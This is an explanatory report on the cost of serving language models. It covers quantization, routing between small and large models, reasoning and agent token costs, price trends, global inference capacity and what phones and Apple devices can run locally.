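If the chip reads all the weights once per token, a single user can get at most about 54 tokens a second at 16 bits and 216 at four bits. The memory left over after loading the weights matters more to a provider, because it holds each user's KV cache. If each cache takes half a gigabyte, the chip has room for 36 users at 16 bits and 129 at four. Four-bit files are somewhat larger than the table shows, because the scaling factors take up space and developers often keep a few sensitive parts at higher precision.

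Models lose little quality if developers quantize them carefully. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Models of every size lost no accuracy with eight-bit floating-point numbers. Eight-bit integers reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percent, and four-bit parameters did about as well as eight-bit integers when the rest of the arithmetic stayed at 16 bits. Switching from the largest Llama to the smallest reduces accuracy far more, so providers generally quantize a model before they switch to a smaller one.

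### What goes wrong in a small model

When OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family in April 2025, it published scores for three sizes of one model side by side, which makes them easy to compare. At the prices of the time, the example answer cost $0.006 on the full model, $0.0012 on mini and $0.0003 on nano.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | mini | nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects (MMLU) | 90.2% | 87.5% | 80.1% |
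| Simple instructions, such as a word limit (IFEval) | 87.4% | 84.1% | 74.5% |
| Instructions spread over a conversation (MultiChallenge) | 38.3% | 35.8% | 15.0% |
| Airline customer service with booking tools (Tau-bench) | 49.4% | 36.0% | 14.0% |

Newer models of every size score far higher, but the pattern is useful. Nano cost a twentieth as much as the full model and scored about a tenth lower on general questions, but nearly three quarters lower on the airline task. A customer-service job takes many steps, and one wrong booking or misread rule ruins the job, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one by the end. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes a twenty-step job 67 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a model that gets each step right 93 percent of the time.

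Everyday requests are closer to the top of that table. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes both as workhorses for common tasks that need less intelligence, and as weaker than Astra. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. Sol made about half as many mistakes as the previous Sol, the most expensive GPT-5.6 model. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, matched the previous Sol at about a hundredth of the cost when set to reason for longer. OpenAI ran this test itself, and conversations that went wrong before are harder than ordinary ones.

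Smaller models lose more factual recall than reasoning ability, because a model stores facts in its parameters and a small model has fewer of them. Distillation can teach a small model a larger one's way of reasoning with a few hundred thousand examples, but the small model can't store everything the larger one does about villages and minor politicians. On SimpleQA, a test of short, obscure questions with one correct answer, OpenAI's o3 got 49 percent right without web access and the smaller o4-mini got 20 percent, according to the company's April 2025 system card for the two models. Yet o4-mini was close to o3 in mathematics and programming.

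An assistant can look facts up instead of relying on memory, but OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers 1 cent per search, and Google charges 1.4 cents after a free allowance. With one search and 5,000 tokens of results, the example answer would cost about 1.1 cents on Luna, compared with 0.7 cents on Sol from memory. A company that runs its own search engine, such as Google, presumably pays much less than these list prices.

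Large models also struggle with long lists of instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With 500 keywords, even the best model included only 68 percent of them. The strongest reasoning models included almost every keyword until the list passed a hundred or more, while weaker models, such as Llama 4 Scout, declined quickly as the list grew. This matters for an assistant because its standing instructions on tone, safety, tools and the user's preferences can be long.

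Training a small model for one particular job can recover much of the loss on that job. In *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models*, Bohdal, Theodosiadis and colleagues (2025) gave a one-billion-parameter model English conversations and asked for summaries in Spanish. They scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1). With only the written instruction, the model scored 18.6. The researchers then trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters of 45 megabytes each, one for summarizing and one for translating. Running the model twice, once with each adapter, raised the score to 37.3. A tiny add-on that combined the adapters achieved 37.2 in a single run. Averaging the two adapters achieved only 27.4, so skill at each task separately did not automatically give the model skill at both together. The study did not include a large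 model for comparison, and word overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality.

The medical tests in *Beyond Benchmarks* show how badly size alone predicts cost. The team ran nine models of 20 to 36 billion parameters on the same two chips, each at its best setting:

- OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b was the cheapest, at $0.11 for all 2,993 requests, and scored 56.4.
- Qwen3-30B cost $0.27 and scored 66.9.
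- WiNGPT-3.5, the team's own 30-billion-parameter model, cost $0.34 and scored 76.2.
- WiNGPT-3.0, an older model of theirs with 32 billion parameters, cost $3.47 and scored 69.6.

WiNGPT-3.0 cost thirteen times as much as Qwen3-30B because it writes out its reasoning, producing 3.4 million output tokens against 0.8 million, and could serve fewer requests at once at an acceptable speed. The team that ran the comparison makes three of the nine models, including the winner, which may have had an advantage on medical questions. The costs are harder to bias, and they show that a small model can lose its price advantage if it reasons at length.

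The same thing works in reverse in long tasks with tools. On OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6 Sol scored 60.5 percent and Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5 scored 60.3, but Sol cost roughly 80 percent less per task, according to Newsroom America. Sol's tokens were only 60 percent cheaper, so it must also have used about half as many. OpenAI chose the settings, with Sol reasoning at a high level and Opus at a medium one. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 at a lower price.

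### Sending each question to the right model

Since small models do well on most everyday requests and badly on some others, a provider can use both. Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can be expected to handle it. The average cost is:

average cost = s × small model's cost + (1 − s) × large model's cost + router's cost

where s is the share of requests that go to the small model. Take Luna as the small model, at $0.00035 for the example answer, and Astra as the large one, at $0.028. The router can itself be a small model that reads the request and writes a one-word verdict. Anthropic recommends Haiku for this job, and reading 1,000 tokens costs $0.0001 on either Haiku or Luna. If 80 percent of requests go to Luna:

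0.8 × $0.00035 + 0.2 × $0.028 + $0.0001 = $0.006

That is 79 percent less than sending everything to Astra. The fifth of requests that go to Astra account for 94 percent of the bill, so making Luna cheaper would hardly help. Moving another tenth of all requests to Luna would nearly halve the average cost, to $0.0032. Sending everything to Sol would cost an average of $0.007, so routing between Luna and Astra is cheaper only if Luna takes more than about 76 percent of requests.

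How much money a smaller model can save depends on what people ask. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) used people's votes between pairs of answers to train routers that send each question to either GPT-4 or Mixtral, a much cheaper open model. While keeping 95 percent of GPT-4's performance, they cut costs by over 85 percent on a set of chat questions, 45 percent on multiple-choice exams and 35 percent on school mathematics.

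### How ChatGPT routes its users

ChatGPT users used to choose a model from a menu. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it replaced the menu with a router that picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Free users got ten messages every five hours, after which a smaller mini model answered.

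The router broke on the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Many paying users also wanted their old models back. Within a week OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them and added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking options.

Routing also added to OpenAI's costs, because it sent people to the expensive model who had never chosen it. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of subscribers to the $20 Plus plan from 7 to 24 percent. These are shares of users, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the shares of messages. If reasoning adds 2,000 tokens to the example answer, it raises the answer's cost from $0.007 to $0.027 at Sol's current prices. If 7 percent of messages used reasoning, the average cost per message would then be 20 percent higher than if none did. At 24 percent of messages,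 it would be 69 percent higher.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the automatic router from the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan. Questions on those plans then went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless the user manually selected reasoning.

The model a user gets now depends largely on their plan, where a router once made more of the choice. In OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT, "GPT-6" in the chat window means GPT-6 Sol, and "GPT-6 Pro" means GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much per token. Only the $100 and $200 Pro plans, Business and Enterprise include GPT-6 Pro, with a cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). In July 2026, Free and Go users of ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex got the middle model, Terra, while paying users could choose between Terra and the cheaper Luna, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier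 with GPT-5.6*. Google also assigned models by plan when it decided in October to keep free Gemini accounts on Flash-Lite. Sorting people by plan is crude, since a free user may ask a hard question and a Pro subscriber an easy one, but it lets the company know in advance what its free users can cost.

### When a cheap answer has to be done twice

A cheap answer that fails may lead to a second request. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar argument when he launched Astra, telling reporters that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software. Astra was OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, but the argument is sound, and we can quantify it.

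Suppose Luna answers first, and whenever it fails the user asks again and Astra answers. The second request includes the failed answer, so it has about 1,500 input tokens and costs $0.032. If f is the share of Luna's answers that fail, the average cost is $0.00035 + f × $0.032. Sending every request straight to Astra costs $0.028 per request, so starting with Luna is cheaper for the provider unless more than about 86 percent of its answers fail. Starting with Sol, at $0.007 per request, is cheaper unless more than about 66 percent fail.

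A failed answer also takes the user's time. If it takes half a minute to read a bad answer and ask again, and the user's time is worth $10 an hour, each failure costs the user about 8 cents, three times the price of the Astra answer. Trying Luna first is then worse than going straight to Astra if more than about 24 percent of Luna's answers fail, assuming that Astra's don't. The provider doesn't pay for the user's time, so it has a reason to use the small model more often than its users would like, until they start leaving.

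When users don't notice a wrong answer, they don't ask again, so the mistake adds nothing to the provider's costs but may do the user serious harm. A small model that admits it doesn't know is therefore more useful than its accuracy alone would indicate. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. The earlier o4-mini was right about as often but almost never declined, so it got most of the questions wrong. If an assistant passed the declined questions to a large model, the average cost at Luna's and Astra's prices would be about $0.015 a question, roughly half the cost of using Astra for all of them. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure, so the small model would need to pass on far fewer ordinary questions.

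## If prices fall so fast, why do bills keep rising?

Companies that run language models spend far more on computing every year, even though the same work keeps getting cheaper. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of that money paid for training, but inference bills also grow because people move to newer models and each request uses more tokens than before.

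### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how quickly the price of a given level of ability falls. It used six benchmarks covering general knowledge, PhD-level science, mathematics, programming and people's votes on which chatbot is better. For each benchmark, it took a well-known model's score, listed the later models that matched it at a lower price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time.

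In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33 percent of the science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent and cost $0.12. Based on the fitted line, the price fell by a factor of about 40 per year.

The other declines ranged from a factor of 9 a year, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo at programming, to a factor of 900 a year, for matching GPT-4o on the science questions. The figure of 900 is based on only four models over seven months, in which the price fell by a factor of about 60, from $7.50 to $0.12, and is extrapolated to a full year at the same pace. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

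These are also prices per token, and a cheaper token doesn't help much if the model needs twenty times as many. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark, counting every token the model used, with prices from April 2024 onward. They fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

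The coefficient c gives the yearly decline in price for a fixed score. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, but only by a factor of 1.7 for the lowest range. The programming benchmark had just 21 price points, too few to rule out the possibility that prices didn't fall.

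More recent figures are similar. Prices for the same score have fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of nearly 13 a year, according to the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, which PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) summarizes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an October 2026 Epoch AI report, which found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

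### The price of the newest model

The best model on sale hasn't become cheaper nearly that fast. Du (2026) collected prices for 318 models and sorted them into tiers. Economy-tier prices halved every 1.1 years and middle-tier prices every 1.55 years. Among flagship models, time explained only 3 percent of the variation in price. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't reason.

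Du's declines are much slower than Epoch AI's because the models in each tier keep improving. A company that halves its costs can halve the price of the old model or sell a better model at the old price, and at the top of the range companies mostly sell a better model. At Epoch AI's mix of three input tokens for every output token, GPT-4 cost $37.50 in March 2023, GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $16. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus cost $30 in 2024 and Opus 5.5 costs $8, but Anthropic now sells a higher-tier model, Fable 5.2, for $16.

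People switch to new models because the old ones can't do some of the things people want. Someone who wants an assistant to rebook a canceled flight may gain a lot from Astra, while someone who only asks about the weather gains little. Users who pay a flat subscription also don't see the difference in cost between models. Epoch AI notes that the big subscriptions have mostly kept the same price while companies added more expensive plans above them.

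Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in the benchmarks. Although the price of reaching any fixed score fell sharply, running a typical new model through the science questions became more expensive over the period because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Meanwhile, token use grew roughly tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, according to Epoch AI. If tokens grow tenfold while the price per token falls by Du's factor of 1.6 to 1.9, spending rises five- or sixfold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) reports a rate close to this for revenue at the leading developers, which grew fivefold a year. The match is partly luck, since Google gives most of its tokens away and Du's prices aren't weighted by use.

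### What reasoning adds

Reasoning tokens can make a reply many times longer. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, tested when this is worth paying for. They work at Lenovo, and they compared 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks, 151 runs in all. Where they could, they set a model with reasoning against a version of the same model without it. Their measure of efficiency is:

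efficiency = accuracy gained, in percentage points ÷ (tokens written with reasoning ÷ tokens written without)

A gain of five points for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even, though they acknowledge that this threshold is a convention. A hospital might pay far more for one point of accuracy, and a provider with a billion free users might pay far less.

Reasoning scored highest on competition mathematics, and it also scored above 1 on average for programming and for following precise instructions. Each step in these tasks depends on the one before, so a model that works through them in order makes fewer mistakes. Reasoning did poorly on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, and on the PhD-level science questions, where thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never stored.

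More reasoning also brought smaller and smaller gains. The multiples below follow from the efficiency scores and accuracy changes that Wani and colleagues report.

| Model and test | Change in reasoning effort | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition mathematics | medium to extra high | about 2 times | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, academic knowledge | medium to extra high | about 6 times | +1.5 points |
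| GPT-5.2, programming | medium to extra high | about 3 times | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, PhD-level science | high to maximum | about 3 times | −1.7 points |

On the academic test, GPT-5.2 at medium effort wrote three to four times as many tokens as it did without reasoning and scored four or five points higher. At extra-high effort, it wrote about twenty times as many and gained another 1.5 points. Reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost across all the runs with reasoning.

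At DeepSeek's cost of $0.30 per million output tokens, adding 2,000 reasoning tokens to the example answer raises its cost from $0.00021 to $0.0008, about four times as much. Five such answers a day for 500 million people would cost about $740 million a year, up from $190 million. If reasoning took the median share of 94.7 percent, it would add about 12,500 tokens, raising the cost to $0.004 per answer and $3.6 billion a year. That median comes from benchmark questions, which are harder than most of what people ask an assistant, so the $3.6 billion is more of a ceiling than an average.

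Faster responses also raise costs. DeepSeek's service wrote about 21 tokens a second, so a user would wait two minutes for 2,500 tokens. To finish in 25 seconds, the provider would have to run at 100 tokens a second. In SemiAnalysis' tests, that speed cost nearly twice as much per token as 30 tokens a second.

### From one answer to thirty steps

An agent is a model that completes a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a calendar. The model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the software resends the request, everything the model has written and everything the tools have returned. The input therefore gets longer at every step, even if each new piece is short.

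Suppose somebody asks an assistant to plan a weekend away, and the job takes 30 steps. The first step has the usual 1,000 input tokens. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool returns 1,500 more, such as a page of hotel prices. The input at step k is then:

input at step k = 1,000 + 2,000 × (k − 1)

By the last step the input is 59,000 tokens long. Over all 30 steps the model reads 900,000 tokens and writes 15,000, a total of 610 times as many tokens as the example answer uses. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the tokens read, to 3.6 million.

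Caching makes most of that reading cheap. Only 59,000 of the 900,000 input tokens are new, and the other 93 percent are repeats. That share is realistic for agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of agent work in which more than 95 percent of the input is already in the cache. The table uses DeepSeek's rate of $0.14 per million uncached input tokens and treats cached tokens as free.

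| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Once a day for 500 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answer | 1,000 | 500 | $0.00021 | $38 million a year |
| With 2,000 reasoning tokens | 1,000 | 2,500 | $0.0008 | $150 million |
| 30-step agent, with caching | 900,000 | 15,000 | $0.013 | $2.3 billion |
| The same, with 2,000 reasoning tokens at each step | 900,000 | 75,000 | $0.031 | $5.6 billion |
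| 30-step agent, no caching or reasoning | 900,000 | 15,000 | $0.13 | $24 billion |

The agent with caching costs about 60 times as much as the example answer, although it uses 610 times as many tokens. The true cost would be somewhat higher, because the chips must still store the cached text and read it back for every token they write. The row with reasoning assumes that the software discards the reasoning after each step. If it kept the reasoning in the history, as some systems do, the model would read nearly 1.8 million tokens.

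The same task costs much more at list prices, about $1.24 on Claude Fable 5.2 with caching. At that price, one task a day for each of 500 million people would cost $226 billion a year. PyTorchKR puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer 2026 at $105 billion, less than half that amount.

The often-repeated estimate that agents use 1,000 times as many tokens comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues' *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). They ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning task about code and 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, describes the figure as a comparison with a "standard query", but the study compared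 agents with other coding tasks, and a consumer's agent would usually do smaller jobs. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching.

A provider would also struggle to set a price for such tasks in advance. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off, and in the expensive runs the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on those that all of them could, probably because they had no good way to tell when to stop. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

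Long professional tasks cost far more than the weekend trip example. According to Arize, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave models 91 office tasks drawn from projects lasting several weeks. Claude Fable 5 cost about $31 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 about $2.40. Fable 5 performed best but met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks.

Agents already account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach many companies' models. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so agents' share of traffic is presumably much lower among ordinary users of ChatGPT or Alexa.

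### How much the world's chips can serve

Both money and the world's supply of chips limit how much AI people can use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It calculated the output of a single rack, corrected the figure to match real benchmark runs, and scaled it up to the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips make up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

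With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 input tokens, a typical length for coding agents, the total falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. Longer inputs need more computation and memory, so each rack can serve fewer users.

Ordinary questions use very little of this capacity. Five example answers a day for each of 500 million people would produce about 14 million output tokens a second, less than 0.1 percent of the capacity for short requests. One 30-step task a day for each person would produce 87 million output tokens a second. The steps average 30,000 input tokens, so these tasks would use around 1.5 percent of the capacity at that length, or 7 percent with reasoning at every step.

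Professional use is much heavier. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Apple or Meta reportedly do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the chips could supply 500 million. Supply for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows tenfold. If that continues, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which may by then be as good as today's best.

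The exercise doesn't account for chips that are used for training or sit idle, which reduce real capacity. But Epoch AI also treated each request as a single turn, which ignores the reuse of cached input that makes agents cheaper, and better software keeps adding capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

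In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated how many agents the chips could run at once. They took expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production, between 2025 and 2027. They converted those shipments into an equivalent number of GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

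An agent here means one session running without a break. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users shared the estimated capacity for the top models equally, and nobody else used the chips, each person would get between 40 minutes and three and a half hours of agent time a day. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, each person could run more than one agent around the clock. Power supplies and data-center construction could delay some of the hardware.

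The same estimate is a reason to doubt that a shortage will last. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, prices would have to fall or chips would sit idle.

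### Will inference always be a burden?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference costs will burden AI for a long time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his argument and responds to it. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which Ord thinks works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. To get the benefit, a provider has to pay for the longer output on every request. Unlike a training cost, this cost doesn't shrink per user as more people sign up.

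Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. He relies on a chart of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In that chart, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The gain from training was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two such increases in training, or 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much.

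Epoch AI agrees that a hard new task can be expensive at first, but disagrees that it stays expensive. Ord had looked at the cost of models that were the best available at release. Companies can later train smaller models to imitate them, teach models to reason in fewer words and run everything on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers plausible, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

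Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its horizontal axis, the estimate uses only a few points, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. But Epoch AI concedes that its own trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the measured price declines may overstate the declines for real use.

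Ord and Epoch AI disagree mostly because they compare different things. Ord is right about people who always want the best model, because its price has no clear downward trend and its replies keep getting longer. Epoch AI is right about tasks that stay the same, which include most of what people ask an assistant, such as questions about the weather. The price of answering these may not fall tenfold in the next year, though, because Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slowest at the least demanding level of ability. That matters little, since small models already answer such questions for a fraction of a cent.

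Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. A tenfold fall over five years is about 1.6 times a year, much slower than the declines above, because Gartner holds the model's size fixed rather than its ability. It also says agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, and providers won't pass all their savings on to customers. If both numbers hold, an agent's task in 2030 will cost the provider half to three times as much as a chatbot's task did in 2025. Gartner expects total spending on inference to rise, since agents can also do many more tasks than a person typing questions.

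## What can a phone or smart speaker run by itself?

A small model can handle most everyday questions, so the user's own device might be able to run it without a server. The model's maximum size depends on how much memory the device has, how fast its chip can read that memory, and how much heat and battery drain the model causes.

### Fitting the model into memory

At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 gigabytes. A recent phone has 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory, but the operating system and open apps share it, and the model needs extra room for its KV cache. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on Google's Pixel phones and could not run one with 1.8 billion parameters on a Pixel 6. The phone ran out of memory, even though it has 8 gigabytes and the model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, needed only about 3.6.

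Tight memory also causes delays. A phone doesn't have enough memory to keep a model loaded all the time, so it loads the model when an app needs it (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *P/D-Device*). *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), an account of building a phone game around a small model, reports that loading on a Pixel 7 Pro takes about 5 seconds for a 600-million-parameter model and 10 seconds for one with 2.6 billion.

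### A ceiling on speed

To write one token, the chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. Its speed therefore has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A good phone can read about 60 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second with the 1.5-gigabyte model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) does the same calculation for a high-end laptop. A 70-billion-parameter model is 38 gigabytes at four bits, and Apple's M4 Max chip reads 400 gigabytes a second, so the laptop can write 10 or 11 tokens a second. It would take about 48 seconds to write the example answer.

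A data-center chip has the same kind of limit, about 90 tokens a second for one user of that model, but it can compensate by processing many users' requests together, which a phone can't do. Storing the parameters in fewer bits raises the limit. Apple compressed the 2025 version of its on-device model to about two bits per parameter, which doubles it.

Real phones run well below the ceiling. The table compares speeds measured by Wang and colleagues and by Oliveira with the maximum the rule gives at 60 gigabytes a second.

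| Model | Phone | Size | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters, 16 bits | Pixel 8 Pro | 1.0 GB | 60 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion, 16 bits | Pixel 8 Pro | 2.8 GB | 21 tokens/s | 7 tokens/s |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Pixel 7 Pro | 0.6 GB | 98 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s |

All three reached between 30 and 40 percent of the ceiling, slightly more than the 30 percent that Epoch AI found for data-center chips. If the 3-billion-parameter model reached a similar share, it would produce about 13 tokens a second and take 37 seconds to write the example answer. That is too slow for a comfortable chat on a screen but three times as fast as speech.

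Newer models of the same size can also be slower. Wang and colleagues compared three generations of Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen model. From the first to the last, its score on school mathematics problems rose from 17 to 42 percent, while its speed on the Pixel 8 Pro phone fell from 23 to 17 tokens a second.

### Why a long input takes so long

Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and a phone's chip is far slower at arithmetic than a server's. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 6 billion for the 3-billion-parameter model. An 8,000-token input, such as a long email thread, therefore takes 48 trillion operations. A phone that managed 5 trillion a second would need about ten seconds before it produced its first word. After that, each token would take about 1 millisecond of arithmetic but at least 25 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so memory speed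 would again be the limit.

Jin and colleagues at Huawei measured how long users wait for the first token of a reply to an 8,000-token input. The wait was more than 10 seconds on a device and less than one second in the cloud. Once the reply starts, both generate text at nearly the same speed for each user.

Wang and colleagues found that reading slows down more than writing as models grow. A 20-fold increase in parameters, from 70 million to 1.4 billion, made writing a token 10 times slower and reading one 158 times slower. At the larger size, the Pixel 8 Pro took 1.9 seconds to read each token, so the example answer's 1,000 input tokens would take more than half an hour. A finished product would be much faster. With better-suited software, Oliveira's older Pixel 7 Pro read 200 to 400 tokens a second, fast enough to read the same input in 2.5 to 5 seconds. Wang and colleagues ran their models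 at 16 bits on software that couldn't process input tokens in parallel, so their trend is more useful than their absolute times.

Jin and colleagues tried to hide the wait while a phone reads the input by having a server start the reply. The server reads the input quickly and writes the first 20 or so tokens. The phone shows these at a slightly slower pace while it reads a shortened version of the input, and then continues the reply itself. Users waited at least 60 percent less time for the first token, and the servers could handle up to 15 times as many requests because each one occupied them only briefly. But the system doesn't work offline and gives up much of the privacy of running the model on the phone, because the user's text still has to go to the server.

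### Heat and battery

A phone has no fan, so if its chip works hard for long, the phone gets hot and slows the chip down, which is called thermal throttling. Because of this, Wang and colleagues used only 100 questions from a test that has 10,000, chosen so that their lengths match those in the full set. Running all 10,000 could take a phone hours or even days for a single model, and the heat would have made the timings unreliable.

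Occasional questions use little battery power. If a phone draws 5 watts while running the model and spends 40 seconds on the example answer, it uses 0.056 watt-hours, or about 0.4 percent of a typical 15-watt-hour battery. The 30-step weekend planner from earlier would have to write 15,000 tokens, which would take 19 minutes at 13 tokens a second. Reading and writing together would use more than a tenth of the battery. The planner would also need a cache for 59,000 tokens of history, while Oliveira gives 4,096 as the typical limit on phones.

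### What Apple ships

Apple has two on-device language models, both announced in June 2026. Apple describes the smaller one, AFM 3 Core, as an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it would take up 10 gigabytes, leaving almost no room for other software on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash, the permanent storage that also holds photos and apps, and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into memory for each request.

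DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models also use a small part of their parameters at a time, but they choose a new set for every token. A phone can't do that, because flash is much slower than memory. Loading a gigabyte of parameters from flash that reads 3 gigabytes a second takes a third of a second, so a phone that did this for every token would write at most three tokens a second. Apple's model instead picks its experts when it reads the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it writes. It also keeps some parameters in memory all the time, which reduces the amount to load.

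Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, came out with iOS 27 on September 14, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*. Apple (2026) lists the supported devices as the iPhone 15 Pro, every iPhone 16 and later models, and iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or newer. The larger on-device model needs an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, a Vision Pro with the M5 chip, or an iPad (M4 or later) or Mac (M3 or later) with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Until then, Apple had put the same on-device model on every supported device, as an Apple employee told a developer in the forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, but app makers now have to plan for two models.

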